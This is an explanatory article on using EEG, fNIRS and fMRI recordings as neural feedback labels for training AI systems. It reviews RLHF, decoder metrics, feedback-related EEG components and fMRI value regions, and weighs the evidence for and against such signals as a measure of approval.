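# EEG and fMRI signals as human feedback for training AI systems

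## What does it mean to train an AI system on brain signals?

Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. People rate a system's outputs or pick the better of two, and training shifts the system toward the kind of output they preferred. Some researchers want to take this feedback from brain activity instead. A person watches what the system does while a device records their brain activity, and a statistical model called a decoder turns the recording into a score. A score that replaces the person's rating is a neural label. Researchers have tried this with systems including simulated robot arms, video-game players and image generators.

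### Feedback from people and from other models

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions and have it write several answers to each of many prompts. Then people compare the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes the usual set-up, in which a rater sees two answers and marks on a scale how much better one is. Training often uses only which answer the rater preferred. Some teams also have people rate single answers, say from 1 to 5, but mostly as extra information. Comparisons work well because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

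Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. They adjust it until the answers people preferred tend to get higher numbers. The next stage doesn't need a rater present. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Robots can be trained the same way, with people judging movements instead of text. The reward model only approximates people's preferences, so systematic mistakes in the labels end up in the trained system.

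Much of this feedback no longer comes from people, because another language model can compare the answers instead. In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course, Lambert recalls that this "became the default" after some early debate, and says a model's label costs less than a cent, compared with one to ten dollars or more for a human's. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists no human comparisons in the preference training of Olmo 3, an open language model. The training used 125,000 pairs in which the larger model's answer counted as the better one, 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 synthetic pairs from longer conversations. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the feedback for commercial models comes from people. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage,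 and that some studies got the best results by sending the hard cases to people and most of the rest to a model.

A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that AI raters can match human raters on summarization and dialogue. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) reports that AI ratings favor long answers and outputs from the rater's own model family, and that they are sensitive to the order of the answers. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels are biased with little noise. Neural labels, which are human data with additional noise, therefore compete with both button presses and AI ratings.

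### What the three devices record

Neurons signal electrically, and electroencephalography (EEG) detects the resulting voltage changes at the scalp. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measure changes in blood oxygen. Active brain tissue takes several seconds to draw in oxygen-rich blood, so both methods lag behind neural activity. The following comparison of the three methods' precision, reach and cost is similar to the one in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026).

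| Method | What it measures | Timing | Spatial precision | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp | Milliseconds | Low; mainly the cortex, the brain's outer layer | Cap with electrodes; portable, fairly cheap |
| fMRI | Blood oxygenation across the whole brain | Delayed by several seconds | Millimetres, deep structures included | Scanner; expensive, and the person must lie still |
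| fNIRS | Blood oxygenation near the surface, by infrared light | Delayed by several seconds | Low to medium; surface only | Headband or cap; portable, mid-priced |

The timing of a brain signal limits how precisely it can be matched to an AI system's actions. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 electrodes a thousand times a second, which let them isolate the two seconds of activity just before a person pressed a button. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) placed an fNIRS headband over the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Its signal has a latency of five to seven seconds, and they scored stretches of about that length. An agent in a fast video game makes many moves in that time, so it is hard to tell from the recording alone which one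 the viewer reacted to.

EEG signals are brief and easily disturbed by movement, which fNIRS tolerates better. Neither method gives a good view of structures deep in the brain, so researchers need fMRI to measure the ones that respond to reward, such as the ventral striatum.

### From recording to reward

A master's thesis from Korea University shows the whole chain. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a simulated robot arm to carry a can past a lemon, a bottle and other obstacles. The steps run like this:

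1. A person watches a robot act while an EEG cap records.
2. Software filters the recording and cuts out a two-second segment.
3. The decoder takes in the segment and puts out a probability, p, that it contains an error-related potential, a change in the EEG within about a second of a person noticing an error.
4. The neural reward is 1 − p. If the decoder puts the chance of an error response at 80%, the arm gets 0.2. If it puts the chance at 10%, the arm gets 0.9.
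5. The learning algorithm adds this to the ordinary reward for the task and adjusts the arm's behaviour to earn more of the total.

The last step has a general form:

r = a·r_task + b·f(n)

Here n is the recording, f is the decoder plus whatever converts its output to a score, and r_task is the reward from the task, such as points for delivering the can and a penalty for collisions. The weights a and b set how much the task reward and the brain signal count, respectively. If a is zero, the brain signal is the entire reward, and if b is zero, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. Kim tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 on the brain signal. The EEG came from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot, not the simulated arm, and Kim replayed it during training as if it were live.

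A neural label can also steer a system without training it. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a person looks at a generated image and the decoder estimates the probability that they are satisfied. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system keeps the image. Otherwise, a second model criticises the image and rewrites the prompt, and the generator tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The generator itself doesn't change, so the next user starts from the same model. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses the signal as a reward, but also to adjust the robot's estimates of how much future reward an action will bring and to help set which recorded attempts get priority in learning.

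All of these systems first need a decoder, which learns from labelled brain recordings. Collecting these recordings from a person to fit the decoder to that person is called calibration. In the image experiment, participants supplied the labels by pressing "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied". In Kim's dataset, the labels recorded whether the robot had actually made an error. Santaniello and colleagues computed labels from the performance of the game-playing or robotic agent, partly by comparing its actions with those of ten near-optimal agents, rather than from the viewer's opinion. The decoders were therefore trained to predict three different things, which affects whether a neural label expresses anyone's judgement.

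### How to read a decoder's score

Papers in this field measure a decoder's performance in several ways, and the same decoder can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Suppose a person watches a robot make 100 movements, 20 of which are errors. The decoder flags 30 movements as errors: 14 of the 20 real errors and 16 of the 80 good movements.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The decoder correctly identified 14 errors and 64 good movements, so its accuracy is 78%. A fake decoder that ignores the brain and always answers "no error" would score 80%. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the accuracy for each class. The real decoder was right on 70% of the errors and 80% of the good movements, so its balanced accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for the fake one.

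F1 measures how well the decoder detects one class, here the errors. It combines precision, the share of flags that were correct (14 of 30, or 47%), with recall, the share of errors that the decoder caught (14 of 20, or 70%). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.56 here. Flagging every movement would give 0.33, and flagging none would give 0. Researchers often average F1 over the classes, so two F1 scores are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

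AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the decoder's raw probabilities, without a cut-off for flagging errors. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher error probability than a randomly chosen good movement. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A decoder with a high AUROC can still miss many errors or flag many good movements if its cut-off is poorly chosen.

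Each of these numbers should be compared with its chance level, the score that guessing would give. Chance accuracy is 50% with two equally common classes and 33% with three. In small experiments, guesses can also beat chance by luck. Someone tossing a coin on 100 balanced trials will get 59 or more right about one time in twenty. The best decoder that Zhang and colleagues tested reached 81% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.88 on images split evenly between satisfied and unsatisfied, so chance accuracy was 50%. Santaniello and colleagues report an average F1 of 67% for telling two levels of performance apart and 46% for three. A lower score is expected with three levels, because guessing among three equally common classes would give an F1 of only about 33%.

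### Why researchers want brain signals

One reason to train on brain signals is to spare the rater some effort. Kim points out that pressing buttons and comparing outputs is tiring and interrupts whatever the person is doing. The brain's response to an error is involuntary, but the rater still has to wear the device, watch the outputs, and often sit through calibration.

Another is moment-by-moment feedback. A rating usually comes once, at the end, but a long answer may be good in one paragraph and wrong in the next. EEG records continuously, and Donoso suggests adding an eye tracker to match each reaction to the passage the person was reading. fMRI is too slow to do this easily for single words, though Donoso thinks it would work for judging a finished answer.

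Brain signals might also let people who cannot speak or move give feedback to AI systems. Zhang and colleagues have in mind conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which can take away speech and movement but leave a person's preferences intact. However, their ten participants were healthy and labelled the calibration data by pressing buttons, which a person with advanced ALS could not do. For these users, the labels would have to be collected another way, or the decoder would have to be trained on other people's data.

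The most ambitious hope is to capture evaluations that people never report. Donoso argues for this in a theoretical paper from January 2026, written at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a Lausanne company that presumably stands to gain if the idea catches on. If B(t) is a person's brain activity over time and A(t) is their observable actions, then A is a projection of B that leaves out most of the detail, because all voluntary actions originate in the brain. Text, ratings and everything else that people produce for AI training belong to A. A brain recording, B*(t), is an imperfect approximation of B. Donoso hypothesizes that B* nevertheless contains some information that A lacks, such as how confident a rater was, how much effort the choice took, or how rewarding an answer felt before the rater settled on a score.

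From this comes a proposal for "reinforcement learning from human brain", which adds one term to RLHF. The model learns to maximise the average, over prompts x and its own answers y, of

r(x, y) + α·B_valuation(x, y) − β·log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The first term is the ordinary reward model, trained on people's stated preferences. The last is the penalty for drifting from the original model. In it, π is the probability that the current model gives an answer, π_ref is the probability under the original, and β is the strength of the penalty. The middle term, which is new, is a number taken from activity in brain regions involved in valuing things, with weight α. No one can scan a person for every answer that comes up in training, so a further model would have to predict this number for answers that nobody has seen. Donoso intends the brain data to supplement ratings. One variant in the paper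 uses signs of confidence to decide how much each rating should count.

A brain recording does not necessarily reveal more about someone's evaluation than their behaviour does, even though behaviour comes from the brain. B* is blurred and partial, and it can miss what A shows plainly, for instance when a rater types a sentence explaining what is wrong with an answer. Researchers can also add to A by asking raters questions, such as how confident they are. The argument for brain data is strongest for reactions that people cannot put into words or do not notice having. Donoso takes a similar view, adopting a suggestion that brain data is worth collecting when it becomes cheaper than behavioural data, or when behaviour cannot reveal the information at all.

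The paper contains no experiment. A later revision cites the image-generation work of Zhang and colleagues as possible first evidence, but their experiment trained only the decoder, which learned to predict what participants had reported by pressing a button. Both the training method and the claim about unreported evaluations therefore remain untested.

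## What does EEG show when someone sees a good or bad outcome?

Seeing an outcome changes a person's EEG within a fraction of a second. The change is small compared with the brain's background activity, so researchers usually present many outcomes of the same kind, line up the recordings at the moment each outcome appeared, and average them. Averaging cancels out most of the unrelated activity and leaves a wave called an event-related potential. Researchers treat its peaks and troughs as separate components, many of which are named for whether they are positive or negative and when they occur. For example, the P300 is a positive peak roughly 300 milliseconds (ms) after the event.

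A neural label usually has to come from a single response. Suppose good and bad outcomes differ by 2 microvolts (µV) on average, and single responses have a standard deviation of 10 µV around those averages. The best cut-off would sort single responses correctly 54% of the time. It would sort averages of 100 responses correctly 84% of the time, because their standard deviation is only 1 µV. Decoders can do better by combining many electrodes and moments, but an effect that looks large in a published graph of averaged responses may be nearly useless as a label.

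### The candidate signals

| Response | Timing | Where it is strongest | What produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-related negativity | Within 100 ms of a mistake | Front and centre of the scalp | Making an error oneself |
| Error-related potential | Within about a second | Mostly front and centre | Noticing an error, one's own or a machine's |
| Feedback-related negativity, or reward positivity | About 200–350 ms after feedback | Front and centre | Learning that a result is bad rather than good |
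| P300 | About 300–500 ms | Centre and back | Rare or unexpected events |
| N400 | About 300–500 ms | Centre and back | Words that don't fit the sentence or the reader's knowledge |
| Late positive potential | From about 400 or 500 ms, often past 800 ms | Centre and back | Emotional words and pictures, pleasant or unpleasant |
| Frontal alpha asymmetry | Measured over seconds or longer | Left compared with right, at the front | Possibly the urge to approach or withdraw |

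The error-related negativity follows a person's own mistake, such as pressing the wrong key. *Revisiting the link between error significance and the error-related negativity* describes an earlier finding that it grows when the error matters more. Several laboratories plan to retest this finding with at least 126 participants per experiment. Someone watching a machine hasn't made the mistake, so the relevant response is the error-related potential. Engineers use that name for the whole waveform that distinguishes noticed errors from correct actions, and it can include several of the other components in the table.

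When people learn the result of a choice, the average voltage over the front of the scalp is lower after a bad outcome than after a good one. Researchers call this difference the feedback-related negativity when they subtract the good-outcome average from the bad-outcome average, and the reward positivity when they subtract the other way. The two names imply different causes, since the difference could come from a drop in voltage after bad outcomes or a rise after good ones.

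The N400 is related to meaning more than to liking. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (Gherman and Zander, 2025) describes an experiment in which people read that Dutch trains are yellow (which is true), white or sour. Both "white" and "sour" produced an N400. The word "white" clashed with what readers knew, even though there is nothing bad about a white train. An N400 might therefore help to flag a false statement, but an unusual word in a good sentence can also produce one.

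The late positive potential has a similar limitation, because pleasant and unpleasant material can both increase it. Researchers usually take the increase as a sign of extra attention. It may show that a sentence affected the reader, but not whether the reaction was pleasant or unpleasant.

Frontal alpha asymmetry compares the strength of alpha waves over the left and right frontal cortex, rather than measuring a response to one event. Alpha waves, at about 8 to 13 cycles per second, tend to be stronger where the cortex is less active. The usual index is ln(right alpha power) − ln(left alpha power), so a higher number suggests relatively more activity on the left. One theory links this pattern to the urge to approach something, but that urge doesn't always reflect approval, because an angry person may also want to move towards whatever caused the anger. The measure also needs a fairly long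 recording, so it is poorly suited to feedback on single words or quick robot movements.

### Better than expected, or just surprising?

The strongest candidate for an evaluative signal is the feedback-related negativity. Holroyd and Coles proposed in 2002 that it carries a signed reward prediction error:

δ = r − V

Here r is the value of what the person got and V is the value they expected. The error is positive when an outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. In this theory, dopamine neurons in the midbrain send the error to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, whose activity reaches the scalp.

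The rival view is that the response largely tracks the unsigned error, |δ|, which measures how far the outcome was from what the person expected, whether better or worse. The unsigned error is a form of salience, and *Monetary Incentives Modulate Feedback-related Brain Activity* points out that rewards and punishments have similar salience despite their opposite valence. Both accounts are biologically plausible, since *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement* cites evidence that some dopamine neurons encode signed errors and others encode unsigned ones.

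A guessing game can tell the two apart. A player picks one of four doors, having learned how many of them hide a prize of 4 cents. With one winning door the expected value is 1 cent, and with three it is 3 cents. That gives four outcomes in a two-by-two design:

| Outcome | Winning doors | Signed error | Unsigned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected win | 1 of 4 | +3 | 3 |
| Expected win | 3 of 4 | +1 | 1 |
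| Expected miss | 1 of 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Unexpected miss | 3 of 4 | −3 | 3 |

If a brain response reflects only the signed error, the gap between wins and misses will be 6 for unexpected outcomes and 2 for expected ones. If it reflects only surprise, there will be no gap in either case. If it reflects only whether the outcome was good or bad, the gap will be the same size in both cases.

The test also works when the response mixes a signed term and a surprise term, a·δ + b·|δ|. Subtracting the response to misses from the response to wins cancels the surprise term, which is the same for both, and leaves 6a for unexpected outcomes and 2a for expected ones. Averaging the two responses cancels the signed term instead, leaving 3b for unexpected outcomes and b for expected ones. But both calculations require the experimenter to know which outcomes were wins. A decoder given a single unlabelled response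 has to separate the two terms by their timing and position on the scalp.

### What the pooled evidence shows

By 2015, dozens of such experiments had produced conflicting results, partly because laboratories measured the response in different ways, sometimes in time windows that did not overlap. In *A neural reward prediction error revealed by a meta-analysis of ERPs*, Sambrook and Goslin avoided this problem by tracing the published waveforms and averaging them, using original data where other researchers supplied it. They included 55 datasets, 8 of them unpublished. The experimenters had varied the size of the reward in 29 datasets and its likelihood in 26.

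The results favoured a signed error. Between roughly 230 and 330 ms, the voltage difference between good and bad outcomes was 1.56 µV when the outcomes were likely and 3.10 µV when they were unlikely. It also grew with the amount at stake, from 1.52 to 2.20 µV. But surprise and reward size also had effects that didn't depend on whether the outcome was good or bad, and these were about twice as large as the signed effects. They peaked later, at 426 ms for surprise and 322 ms for size, and Sambrook and Goslin suspect that they belong to the P300. A decoder trained on the whole waveform could therefore learn to detect surprising or large outcomes rather than good or bad ones.

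*Revisiting the electrophysiological correlates of valence and expectancy in reward processing* (Paul, Angus and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger direct test. Thirteen laboratories ran the four-door game with 370 people and included up to 360 of them in the main analyses. The test repeated a 2005 experiment by Hajcak and colleagues, who studied 17 people and concluded that the feedback-related negativity reflects only whether an outcome was good or bad, and that the P300 reflects only how expected it was.

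The replication contradicted that division, because both responses varied with both factors. Paul and colleagues report effect sizes as partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. At the front of the scalp, the effect size for good versus bad outcomes was 0.66, with an average of 7.4 µV after wins and 1.2 µV after misses. That is a very large effect, and probably the best evidence that EEG contains information about valence. Expectation had a much smaller effect on the gap between wins and misses (0.08). All 13 laboratories found a larger gap for unexpected outcomes, but only four found a statistically significant difference on their own.

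The P300 depended about equally on expectation (0.37) and valence (0.32). It averaged 16.7 µV after unexpected outcomes and 13.5 µV after expected ones, compared with 16.0 µV after wins and 13.6 µV after misses. A large P300 could therefore reflect either a good outcome or an unexpected one. When Paul and colleagues used a statistical method to separate overlapping components in 230 of the participants, the part of the P300 that peaked at 366 ms varied with expectation but showed no significant effect of valence, which appeared in later activity. *Evidence for parietal reward prediction errors using great grand average meta-analysis* (Stewardson and Sambrook, 2020) argues that prediction errors also appear at the back of the scalp.

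The replication doesn't fit the signed-error theory perfectly either. According to the table above, surprise should change the response by the same amount for wins and misses. Unexpected wins produced a response 1.25 µV higher than expected wins, but unexpected misses differed from expected ones by only 0.34 µV, which was not significant. Paul and colleagues suggest that players learned little of interest from misses, since nobody lost money. Alternatively, the response may register pleasant surprises better than disappointments, which would make it less useful for catching an AI system's mistakes.

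The best support for the salience view comes from experiments with punishments. Gu, Hu and colleagues used both money and electric shocks in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors* (2016), and attributed the feedback response to salience. *The feedback-related negativity reflects "more or less" prediction error* offers a third account, in which the response tracks whether a person got more or less of something than expected. On that account, escaping a loss should produce a similar EEG response to missing a prize, even though the first outcome is good and the second is bad.

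Sambrook and Goslin argue that their meta-analysis refutes a pure salience account. They note that some studies supporting that account measured the response at about 220 ms, before the signed effect appears. The objection is fair, but their meta-analysis covered only experiments with money, so it can't settle what happens with pain. The evidence shows a signed component for small monetary rewards, mixed with a substantial response to surprise. It is much less clear how far the signed component extends to other kinds of good and bad outcomes, especially a paragraph of text, which differs more from a shock or a 4-cent prize than those two differ from each other.

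### Steering a cursor without trying

Even a mixed signal can be useful if the task is simple enough. In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016), participants watched a cursor jump between the points of a grid, one corner of which was the target. Their brain responses guided the cursor, but they did not know they were giving feedback. TU Berlin's press release, *Without words*, compares the set-up to a party game in which children call out "hot" or "cold" to guide a blindfolded player.

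Nineteen people took part, and 16 of them went on to the live test. For calibration, each person watched a cursor make 600 random moves on a four-by-four grid while 64 electrodes recorded their EEG. The researchers trained a decoder to distinguish moves straight towards the target from moves at least 135 degrees off course. In the live test, the decoder classed each move as correct or incorrect, and the computer made the cursor more likely to repeat directions classed as correct.

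| Grid | Random cursor | Steered by EEG | Steered by perfect feedback (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 27 moves | 13 moves | 10 moves |
| 6 × 6 | 90 moves | 23 moves | 14 moves |

The figures are the median numbers of moves needed to reach the target. On the larger grid, which the decoder had not been trained on, EEG feedback closed 88% of the gap between random movement and perfect feedback. It helped that the computer had only eight directions to learn about and could try each several times, so one wrong label did little harm. The decoder would not get this repetition with an assistant that writes a different answer every time.

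A peak in the brain response at about 180 ms, strongest at the front of the scalp, also changed steadily with the angle between the move and the target, although responses to the three worst groups of moves did not differ significantly from one another. Zander and colleagues traced most of the useful signal to the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain.

Zander and colleagues interpret the brain response as a violated expectation. The cursor moved at random during calibration, with no bias toward the target, so the rarity of bad moves can't explain the response. They suggest that people kept predicting the appropriate move anyway. If so, the response reflected how each move compared with what should have happened, which is closer to an evaluation than plain surprise would be.

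The EEG response still reflects an evaluation by a given standard. Participants had to judge whether each move was acceptable for reaching the target and press a key to answer. The computer did not use the key presses, but people were deliberately applying a rule. The experiment therefore doesn't separate wanting the cursor to reach the target from sorting its moves by that rule. One way to separate them would be to pay people whenever the cursor missed the target while still asking them which moves led towards it. Kim's robot arm learned from responses to similar errors, where it was also clear in advance what counted as a mistake.

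### Reading a sentence and disagreeing with it

Zander later applied the method to language. He and Gherman tested whether a decoder could detect three reactions that might be relevant to a chatbot: noticing a morally charged word, noticing a factual error, and agreeing or disagreeing with a moral statement. Both worked at a university and at Zander Laboratories, a company in the field.

Eighteen students took part, and the analysis included 13. The researchers excluded one who had not followed an instruction and four whose eye-tracking data, needed for a separate part of the project, were poor. None were native English speakers, though all rated their English as very good. The researchers had selected the students using questionnaires on prejudice and social hierarchy, so that they could predict which moral statements the group would accept.

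In the moral task, participants watched 16 news clips of about a minute each, on subjects such as racism and women's rights. After each clip, they read ten statements that the researchers had written but presented as strangers' comments. The words appeared one at a time, and the last word determined the statement's meaning, as in "Women in Iran deserve more independence." Participants then pressed a button for agree, disagree or uncertain. The factual task used the same format for 160 factual statements, half of them false, such as "A baby cat is called a puppy."

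Gherman and Zander dropped every statement on which a participant's answer differed from the intended one, about 17 of 160 in the moral task and 9 of 160 in the factual task. For each person, they trained a decoder on the average voltage in twelve 50-ms windows, from 200 to 800 ms after the word appeared. They used 80% of the data for calibration and 20% for testing.

| Comparison | Accuracy in calibration | Accuracy on held-out data | People above chance in calibration |
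|---|---|---|---|
| Morally charged or neutral word | 78% | 76% | 13 of 13 |
| True or false statement | 66% | 62% | 12 of 13 |
| Moral agreement or disagreement | 49% | 52% | 1 of 13 |

Removing the parts of the recording that did not seem to come from the brain, such as eye and muscle activity, lowered the held-out scores to 74% for charged words and 59% for false statements. The score for agreement stayed at 52%, close to chance.

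The best result is also the hardest to interpret. The charged words always came last, after a cross on the screen, and were shown for a second and a half. The neutral words, such as "should" and "concept", came from the middle of sentences and disappeared sooner. Charged words are also more emotional, and here they completed the meaning of the sentence. A decoder could have reached 78% by detecting any of these differences. Gherman and Zander acknowledge this and describe the result as a broader reaction to charged words rather than a specifically moral one.

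The comparison of true and false statements is fairer because the critical word came at the end of both. The decoder found a modest but real difference between them. The averaged recordings showed a later positive wave instead of the expected N400, perhaps because the participants were reading in a second language. The decoder's 62% accuracy is too low to trust for any one statement, and it came from short sentences with obvious errors. The participants also knew the right answers, whereas someone who believed a false statement would have no reason to produce an error response to it.

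Of the three comparisons, agreement versus disagreement is the cleanest and the closest to approval. Both classes consisted of emotionally charged final words in similar sentences, so the decoder could not use position or emotional weight to tell them apart. It performed at chance, and one person in 13 scored above the threshold, about what luck would produce at the 5% level Gherman and Zander used.

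The experiment was small, so it doesn't rule out a faint signal. Held-out accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, so the true average could plausibly be between roughly 47% and 57%. But Gherman and Zander also cite an earlier doctoral thesis by Andreessen, who tried single-trial decoding on data from two other experiments on moral statements. Although the original researchers had found differences between acceptable and unacceptable statements in the averaged waves, Andreessen's decoders could not reliably find them in single responses.

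In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, participants judged whole pictures, and a decoder could sometimes predict a favourable answer. This does not establish that the same signal exists when a reader reaches the end of a sentence and quietly disagrees.

### From prediction error to approval

Even a perfect reading of the signed prediction error would not measure approval, because the error also depends on what the user expected. If a user values an answer at 8 out of 10, the error is 0 if they expected an 8 and +5 if they expected a 3. The answer's value is the error plus the expected value (r = δ + V), so a developer who wants to know how good the answer was also needs to know what the user expected.

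According to the learning theory behind the signed-error account, as people learn to expect an outcome, the response should move from the outcome to whatever first predicts it. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* (2026) supports this for the reward positivity. Someone who has learned to trust an assistant might therefore respond when it starts to answer and hardly at all when the good answer arrives. A weak response to the answer could mean that the person didn't care about it or that they had good reason to expect a good answer.

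It is also uncertain which expectation the brain uses. Sambrook and Goslin describe an experiment by Walsh and Anderson in which people who had been told the odds acted on them at once, but their feedback response adjusted only gradually, with experience. Other studies link the response to people's stated predictions, and in the four-door game a cue on each trial changed it. If the response follows experience more than knowledge, asking users what they expect would not be enough to correct the label.

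The signal may also be weaker in raters because they mostly watch rather than act. In Sambrook and Goslin's meta-analysis, the signed effect averaged 2.47 µV when people's actions determined the outcome, 0.88 µV when they were guessing, and only 0.07 µV when they had no meaningful choice to make. The last figure comes from five datasets, and the researchers excluded experiments in which people observed someone else's performance, so it doesn't show that observers of an AI system have no such response. The cursor experiment suggests that observers can have one, at least when they are judging every move. But someone passively reading a chatbot's output may produce a much weaker signal than a player who has just chosen a door. Developers also can't assume that the signal matches how people feel about the outcome, because the studies that Sambrook and Goslin cite mostly found a poor match between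 the feedback response and people's own emotional ratings.

Developers could check for some of these problems during calibration. Most calibration sets contain good outcomes that people expect and bad ones that surprise them, so a decoder can score well by detecting surprise alone. A better set would also include equal numbers of unexpectedly good and predictably bad outputs. The decoder should then be able to tell good from bad within both the surprising and the unsurprising group. If its accuracy falls to chance in either group, its labels for that group shouldn't count as approval, even if its overall score is high.

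## What does fMRI show about value and emotion?

fMRI covers the whole brain, including the deep structures that EEG misses, so researchers can use it to study particular regions that respond to reward or to search for patterns of activity that accompany a feeling.

### From neurons to blood

Active neurons use oxygen, which they take from haemoglobin in the blood. Haemoglobin without oxygen slightly distorts the scanner's magnetic field and weakens the signal. When neurons become active, nearby vessels widen and bring in more oxygen than the neurons use, so the share of haemoglobin without oxygen falls and the signal usually rises. Researchers call this the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, and they record it in voxels, small cubes of brain about 3 mm across.

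Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured the steps in 40 people. Where the BOLD signal rose during mental arithmetic, blood flow increased by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%. The two are related by

oxygen use = blood flow × oxygen content of arterial blood × fraction extracted

so the fraction of oxygen that the tissue extracted fell to about 1.031 / 1.065, or 97% of its earlier value. The blood that remained was richer in oxygen, and the BOLD signal rose by 0.37%.

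According to Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, most of the response to an event arrives within 4 to 6 seconds, but traces can last for up to 24. A fixed delay would be easy to correct, since a decoder could simply look a few seconds later. Overlap is harder to deal with. If events at times t₁, t₂ and so on produce responses of sizes a₁, a₂ and so on, the signal is roughly

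y(t) = a₁·h(t − t₁) + a₂·h(t − t₂) + … + noise

where h is the slow rise and fall that follows a single brief event. Suppose a chatbot's answer appears one sentence every two seconds, and the reader likes one sentence and dislikes the next. If liking raises the signal in some region and disliking lowers it, the two responses will partly cancel. Software that knows when each sentence appeared can try to separate them, but small measurement errors then turn into larger errors in the estimates.

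Researchers often separate overlapping responses by repeating each kind of event many times, at varied intervals, and estimating the average response to each kind. That doesn't help when every sentence is new. The alternative is to wait between events. Smith and colleagues showed one picture every 11 seconds, which allows about 330 reactions an hour.

### Does a stronger signal mean more activity?

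Researchers usually read a rise in the BOLD signal as more neural activity and a fall as less. Epp and colleagues checked this against estimates of oxygen use, comparing arithmetic with an easy letter task. In about 40% of the voxels whose BOLD signal changed significantly, estimated oxygen use moved in the opposite direction.

They attribute this to some tissue meeting extra demand mainly by extracting more of the oxygen already passing through it. In the standard model they used, a 23% increase in oxygen use with only a 5% increase in blood flow would lower the BOLD signal by 1.3%. The tissue would be extracting 1.23 / 1.05, or about 1.17 times, its usual fraction of oxygen, leaving more haemoglobin without oxygen.

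The estimates of oxygen use behind this finding are noisy. *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* (2026) reanalyses data from 38 of the participants. It counts a voxel as agreeing or disagreeing only if the change in oxygen use was statistically significant across participants.

| BOLD signal during arithmetic | Opposite to oxygen use, original analysis | Opposite, reanalysis | Same direction, reanalysis | Unclear, reanalysis |
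|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 31% | 0.4% | 26.0% | 73.6% |
| Fell | 66% | 14.6% | 1.7% | 83.7% |

A reviewer of the reanalysis points out that oxygen use in the unclear voxels may have stayed the same, or the experiment may have been too weak to detect a change, so these voxels aren't evidence of agreement. Where the data did give an answer, oxygen use almost always rose when the BOLD signal rose, but usually did not fall when the signal fell. *Task-evoked deactivations* reports a similar mismatch for glucose, the brain's main fuel, whose use increased during a demanding task in some regions where the BOLD signal stayed flat or fell.

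So a rise can reasonably be read as more activity, at least when averaged over a region and a group of people, but a fall is much more ambiguous. A decoder can work without an interpretation of rises and falls, as long as the signal relates to brain activity in the same way during calibration and use. Epp and colleagues found some evidence that it may not. Among voxels whose signal rose in one task and fell in another, 48% had signal changes in the same direction as oxygen use in one task and in the opposite direction in the other. If better measurements confirm this, a decoder calibrated on one task could give wrong results from the same voxels during another.

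A viewer's arousal, or general alertness, might also affect a BOLD-based label, whatever they think of the output. The Transmitter describes research in mice in which blood flow changed with the animals' behaviour and arousal, and quotes one of the researchers as saying that the blood signal reflects more than how fast neurons are firing.

### Two regions that follow value

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) lies low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The ventral striatum is deeper in the brain and receives many connections from dopamine neurons. Both tend to become more active when people see or receive something they want.

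The main evidence is *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013), a meta-analysis of 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants. The studies compared outcomes that differed in subjective value, meaning that people would choose one over the other. These outcomes included money, drinks, music and social feedback, but not physical pain. For every point in the brain, Bartra and colleagues calculated the percentage of studies that reported an effect within 10 mm.

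Of the 200 studies that found stronger responses to better outcomes, 145 found them in the striatum and 112 in the vmPFC. Of the 77 that found stronger responses to worse outcomes, only 22 found them in the striatum and 12 in the vmPFC.

As with EEG, a response to rewards could reflect either value or salience. A region that tracks value should respond most to large prizes and least to large losses, while one that tracks salience should respond more to large prizes and losses than to small ones. Bartra and colleagues found the salience pattern in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, and in parts of the striatum. The vmPFC and the front of the ventral striatum looked more like value regions. They responded both when people considered a choice and when they received an outcome, whether the reward was money or an immediate pleasure such as juice. A signal that puts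 such different rewards on one scale would be a natural candidate for a reward signal in AI training.

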